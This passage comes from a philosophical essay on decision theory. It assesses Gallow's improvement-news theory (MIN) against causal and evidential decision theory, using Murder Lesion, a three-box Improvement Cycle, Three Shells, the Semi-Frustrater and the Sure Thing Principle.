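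Value of shooting = −30 + 40 × 0.8² = −30 + 40 × 0.64 = −4.4

Refraining is still worth 0, so a risk-averse causalist refrains without considering what shooting would reveal. Solomon doesn't say whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. Causalists can adopt Buchak's theory if it is, or dismiss the intuition against shooting as a familiar mistake if it isn't.

This refusal to shoot doesn't last if Mary deliberates further, though. In Solomon's version of the Psychopath Button, Paul can become certain that he won't press and still think it best not to. But if Mary becomes certain that she will refrain, her chance of hitting rises to 18/19 and shooting is worth about 5.9. A risk-averse Mary who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up about 13% likely to shoot, and again either act is permissible. So combining the two defences doesn't give Egan the verdict he wants.

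Risk aversion and MIN are also hard to tell apart by changing the prize. On Mary's starting beliefs, the risk-averse causalist shoots once a hit is worth more than about 16.9, and MIN recommends shooting above about 16.8. The thresholds are close only by coincidence. A case without the lesion separates the two explanations. Suppose that one cartridge in five is faulty and sends the bullet wide. Mary's chance of missing is still 20%, but her choice is no longer evidence about whether a shot would miss. Shooting is worth 2 however likely she is to shoot, so Joyce says she should shoot. MIN also recommends shooting, since the improvement news is +2 for shooting and −2 for refraining. But the risk-averse causalist still values shooting at −4.4 and refrains.

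If this kind of risk aversion fully explained the objection to shooting, shooting should seem equally foolish in both stories. If it seems worse when there is a lesion, part of the objection must come from something else, most obviously what shooting reveals about Mary's aim. But someone who would also refuse to shoot with the faulty cartridges isn't following MIN, so their refusal in Egan's original story is weak evidence for MIN.

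## What the theory costs and whether it is still causal

When Mary has a second gun, MIN's comparisons form a cycle. EDT and orthodox CDT cannot produce such cycles, because each gives every act a single score and ranks the acts by their scores. Under MIN, how well refraining does depends on which act Mary compares it with, because each comparison uses what she would believe if she chose each of the two acts. Two acts allow only one comparison, so no conflict can arise, but with three or more Gallow needs a rule for deciding which comparisons to follow.

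### Breaking the circle

Gallow illustrates his rule with a case called Improvement Cycle. You must take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. If a predictor expected you to take P, she put $50 in R. If she expected Q, she put $150 in P, and if she expected R, she put $100 in Q. She left the other two boxes empty. She is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are split evenly. What you should expect to find in each box depends on which one you take:

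| | In P | In Q | In R |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you take P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| If you take Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| If you take R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

If you take P, you expect to be 5 better off than if you had taken Q. If you take Q, you expect to be 110 worse off than if you had taken P. So P beats Q by 115. In the same way, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15.

Barnett accepts that your preferences should then be circular. Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational, and suspects they are impossible, because someone who is disposed to trade R for Q and Q for P is already disposed to trade R for P. He treats each comparison as a reason for a preference, which is stronger when the margin is larger. You go through the preferences from strongest to weakest, striking out any that would complete a circle with those you have kept. Here you keep P over Q and Q over R and strike out R over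 P, so you should take P.

Gallow adapted this procedure from a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman, which uses the size of a candidate's majority where Gallow uses the margin. When reasons are equally strong, their order on the list can affect the result, so Gallow considers different ways of breaking the tie (within some consistency constraints) and permits any act that ranks first under at least one of them. For example, if every prize in Improvement Cycle is $100, you may take any box.

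The procedure has some attractive results. Gallow proves that an act that wins all its pairwise comparisons always ranks first. In his version of the Frustrater, the sure $40 is in a third box instead of an envelope. That box beats each of the others by 24, so you should take it, which orthodox CDT never recommends.

### Three ways of refraining

With two acts, MIN agrees with orthodox CDT as applied by someone who thinks both acts equally likely. Giving every act the same probability and maximising expected value would be a simpler way to extend this to more than two acts, but the answer would then depend on how finely you divide up the options.

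Suppose Mary can refrain by going home, by going to the cinema or by staying where she is. She doesn't care which, and each is the same evidence about the lesion. If she gives all four acts equal probability, then on Joyce's figures:

Pr(lesion) = 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/19 ≈ 0.21

U(shoot) ≈ 10 − 40 × 0.206 ≈ 1.8

So she should shoot by this rule, although she should refrain if there is only one way to refrain. Under MIN, each of the three ways of refraining beats shooting by 8.8 and ties with the other two, so she should still refrain. Gallow proves that adding an equivalent act never affects whether MIN permits the others.

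This is a good argument against assigning equal probabilities, but a weaker one against orthodox CDT. Someone who is 24% likely to shoot needn't become more likely to shoot when she notices that the cinema is open. Joyce's deliberator would also end up 9/28 likely to shoot, however many ways of refraining she had.

### Ranking the only ratifiable act last

Gallow takes another case, Three Shells, from Brian Skyrms. There is always $1 under shell F. If a perfect predictor expected you to choose F, there is nothing under G or H. If she expected G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H, and if she expected H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H. F is the only ratifiable act, because if you choose either G or H, you know that the other of the two has $1 more under it.

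Under MIN, F comes last. If you choose G, you are 8 better off than if you had chosen F, while if you choose F, you are 1 better off than if you had chosen G. So G beats F by 7. H also beats F by 7, and G and H tie.

This seems right for someone who hasn't made up her mind. Without H, G would be ratifiable too, and it is hard to see why adding H back should make $1 more attractive than $9. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use a close variant of the case to argue that being ratifiable doesn't make an act more worth choosing. But they also think that someone highly confident that she will choose the $1 shell is required to choose it. She has good reason to believe that the other shells are empty. Under MIN, she should still choose G or H, because the theory's advice doesn't depend on what she expects to do. That stability helps in Murder Lesion but is harder to accept here.

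### Choosing a dominated act

Causalists will probably be more troubled by a case that Spencer and Wells call the Semi-Frustrater. You press a white or a black button with either hand, and get whatever is in the box of that colour. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box you won't get, but she scanned only half your brain. She is 90% reliable if you use your right hand and only 50% reliable if you use your left. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand.

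Whether you press white or black, using your right hand causally dominates using your left, because you get $5 more wherever the money is. But you should expect only 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 if you use your right hand, and $50 if you use your left.

Under MIN, using your right hand beats using your left on the same button by 5 + 5 = 10. Now compare pressing white left-handed with pressing black right-handed. If you do the first, you expect that the second would have paid 5 more. If you do the second, you expect 15, when the first would have paid 90. So:

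N(left white, right black) = (50 − 55) − (15 − 90) = 70

Pressing black left-handed beats pressing white right-handed by the same amount. The four preferences form a cycle, so you keep the two with a margin of 70 and must drop one of the two with a margin of 10. Either pressing white left-handed or pressing black left-handed then ranks first, depending on which preference you drop. You may press either button, but only with your left hand, so you must choose a dominated act.

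Spencer and Wells agree with this verdict, and explain why it doesn't commit them to opening one door in Newcomb's Problem. People who open one door get richer because a million is nearly always available when they choose. In the Semi-Frustrater, the same amount is available whichever hand people tend to use, so the left-handers' success cannot come from having more money available to them.

Gallow responds that domination always gives you a reason against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it. He compares the Semi-Frustrater to a choice in which God will give you as many days in heaven as you like, provided you name a finite number. Every number is dominated by a larger one, yet it must be permissible to name some number. Whatever you do in the Semi-Frustrater, you likewise have reason to prefer an alternative. Gallow thinks that a complaint that applies to every act doesn't rule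 any of them out.

The comparison is not exact, because every option in the heaven case is dominated, whereas in the Semi-Frustrater you could avoid dominated acts by using your right hand. The complaint applies to every act only if you count improvement news as the same kind of reason as domination, and a causalist who treats domination as decisive will not accept that.

Gallow calls such cases esoteric, but Mary's choice with the second gun is one of them. Refraining beats the usual gun by about 8.8, the second gun beats refraining by about 7.9, and the usual gun beats the second by only 2. So on Gallow's theory, Mary should strike out her preference for the usual gun over the second and shoot Alfred with the second gun, although the usual gun would be better by 1 with or without the lesion. If she could no longer refrain, she should switch to the usual gun. Spencer and Wells's explanation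 doesn't help here, because people who choose the second gun are luckier in the options they had. Only 20% of them have the lesion, compared with two-thirds of those who choose the usual gun. Mary would be giving up 1 to choose an act that is better evidence that she lacks the lesion, which looks a lot like managing the news.

None of this can happen when there are only two acts. The formula for N can be rewritten as:

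N(A,B) = Σ [Pr(K | A) + Pr(K | B)] · [D(AK) − D(BK)]

If A causally dominates B, the second bracket is positive in every state, so N(A,B) is positive and you should prefer A. In Murder Lesion as Egan describes it, neither act dominates the other, and changing the payoffs could not make MIN favour a dominated act.

### The Sure Thing Principle

Even when there are only two acts to choose from, MIN violates a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which orthodox CDT satisfies. Suppose your choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and acts A and B are equally rational supposing E is false. The principle then requires that A is at least as rational as B overall if and only if it is at least as rational supposing E is true. For example, if you are offered a bet on whether the world will end tonight, you can ignore the possibility that it will, because nobody would pay up if it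 did.

A small addition to Murder Lesion shows how MIN violates this. Alfred has good instincts and may have left town last night. He is 60% likely to have gone if Mary shoots and certain to be at home if she refrains, though her choice doesn't affect where he is. If he has gone, both acts are worth 0. If he is at home, Joyce's figures apply and she should refrain. But her expected loss from shooting is now 40% of 16.7, or about 6.7, while her expected loss from refraining is still 7.9. So under MIN she should shoot, even though she should refrain if Alfred is at home and her choice makes no difference if he isn't.

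Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves that this problem is not peculiar to MIN. For the proof, a stable theory has to rank all the available acts, without circles, using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state conditional on each act. He makes two further assumptions:

- It is irrational to choose an act if there is some amount that it always falls short of and every alternative always exceeds.
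- For someone who is neutral about risk, replacing uncertain payoffs with certain ones equal to their expected values, conditional on each choice, makes no difference to which acts are rational.

No stable theory that meets both assumptions satisfies the Sure Thing Principle. Gallow proves this by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever you do, that A pays 1 and B pays 0. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has made sure that the act you choose pays 0 and the other pays 1. In the 10% case, A is more rational by the first assumption. In the other case, the two acts are in the same position, so they are equally rational. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that A is more rational overall.

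The expected payoffs are as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| If you choose A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| If you choose B | 1 | 0 |

Next, Gallow adds a possibility that can arise only if you choose A, and in which both acts pay the same. Under the principle, you should ignore this possibility, but adding it shrinks the gap between the expected payoffs in the top row. It follows that widening or narrowing the gap in a single row, or raising or lowering both its figures by the same amount, cannot change which act is rational. So you can replace 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. The two acts are then in the same position again and must be equally rational, which contradicts the earlier result that A is more rational.

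The proof shows why MIN cannot be revised to satisfy the principle. A stable theory that satisfied it would have to ignore the size of each gap, and Mary's reason for refraining is that 16.7 is a larger expected loss than 7.9. But most of MIN's rivals have the same problem. EDT is stable, so the theorem applies to it too. Joyce's theory is not stable in Gallow's sense, because its advice can depend on where you start deliberating, but Gallow notes that it also violates the principle. Orthodox CDT as Armendt defends it satisfies the principle, but its advice changes as Mary makes up her mind.

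### Knowingly choosing the best

Spencer has a different objection to the two-act rule. He thinks it must be permissible to choose an option if you know that you will choose it and that it is better than every alternative. He calls this a platitude in his abstract on PhilPeople.

Gallow illustrates the objection with the case of Amelia, who must choose between envelopes a and b. If her fairy godfather predicted a, he put $1 in it, and if he predicted b, he put $2 in it. The other envelope is empty, and Amelia is certain that he predicted correctly. Choosing a brings improvement news of +1 and choosing b brings +2, so under MIN she must choose b. Suppose she has decided on a and knows that she will take it. She can then work out that a contains $1 and b contains nothing, so she knows that a is better, but under MIN she still may not take it.

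Gallow accepts this, but replies that orthodox CDT and Spencer's own theory violate the principle too. Casey has to choose between envelopes c and d, and is certain that his fairy godmother predicted his choice correctly. If she predicted c, she put $1 in it, and if she predicted d, she put $100 in it. Suppose Casey is 99% confident that he will take c, and that this is enough for him to know it. He then knows that c is the better envelope. But the expected value of c is 0.99 and the expected value of d is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so he must take d on orthodox CDT. He must also take d on Spencer's theory, since d would look even better if he chose it.

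Someone could object that Casey doesn't know what he will do, because knowledge requires certainty. But if Amelia were certain that she would take a, her probabilities conditional on taking b might be undefined. MIN might then give her no advice, so there would be nothing to object to. Gallow thinks it is better to give up the principle. You can know that you won't need insurance and still be rational to buy it, if the small chance that you are wrong matters enough.

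That explains Casey's case better than Amelia's. Casey should take d because of a small chance of a large prize. Amelia has no such reason to take b over a. If she is 99% confident that she will take a, the expected value of a is 0.99 and that of b is only 0.02, but under MIN she still has to take b. Spencer could restrict his principle to options that also have the highest expected value, and the objection would then apply to MIN but not to orthodox CDT.

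Neither version threatens MIN's verdict about Mary. Amelia's choice of a is evidence that a is the better envelope, whereas Mary's decision is self-frustrating. If she knows which act she will choose, she should think the other would probably be better, so she cannot know that she is choosing the best one.

### Three tests for a causal theory

Whether MIN is still a causal theory depends on what you require of one. If you require it to measure acts by the difference they make, MIN meets that requirement, because anything that makes both acts better or worse by the same amount, such as the migraines, cancels out.

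MIN meets the more familiar requirement that the contestant in Newcomb's Problem should open both doors. More generally, an act that dominates every alternative wins all its pairwise comparisons, so it ranks first however many acts are available.

Orthodox CDT also satisfies the stricter requirement never to prefer a dominated act to the act that dominates it. MIN violates this requirement in the Semi-Frustrater and when Mary has a second gun. Spencer and Wells think causalists should drop the requirement anyway. They defend taking both boxes because you know it will get you the most money, and would still know this after deciding to do it. In the Semi-Frustrater, you don't know this about any of the four acts, so their argument doesn't rule out the left-handed presses. A causalist who keeps the dominance requirement can still use MIN for Mary's original choice, but not once she has a second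 gun.
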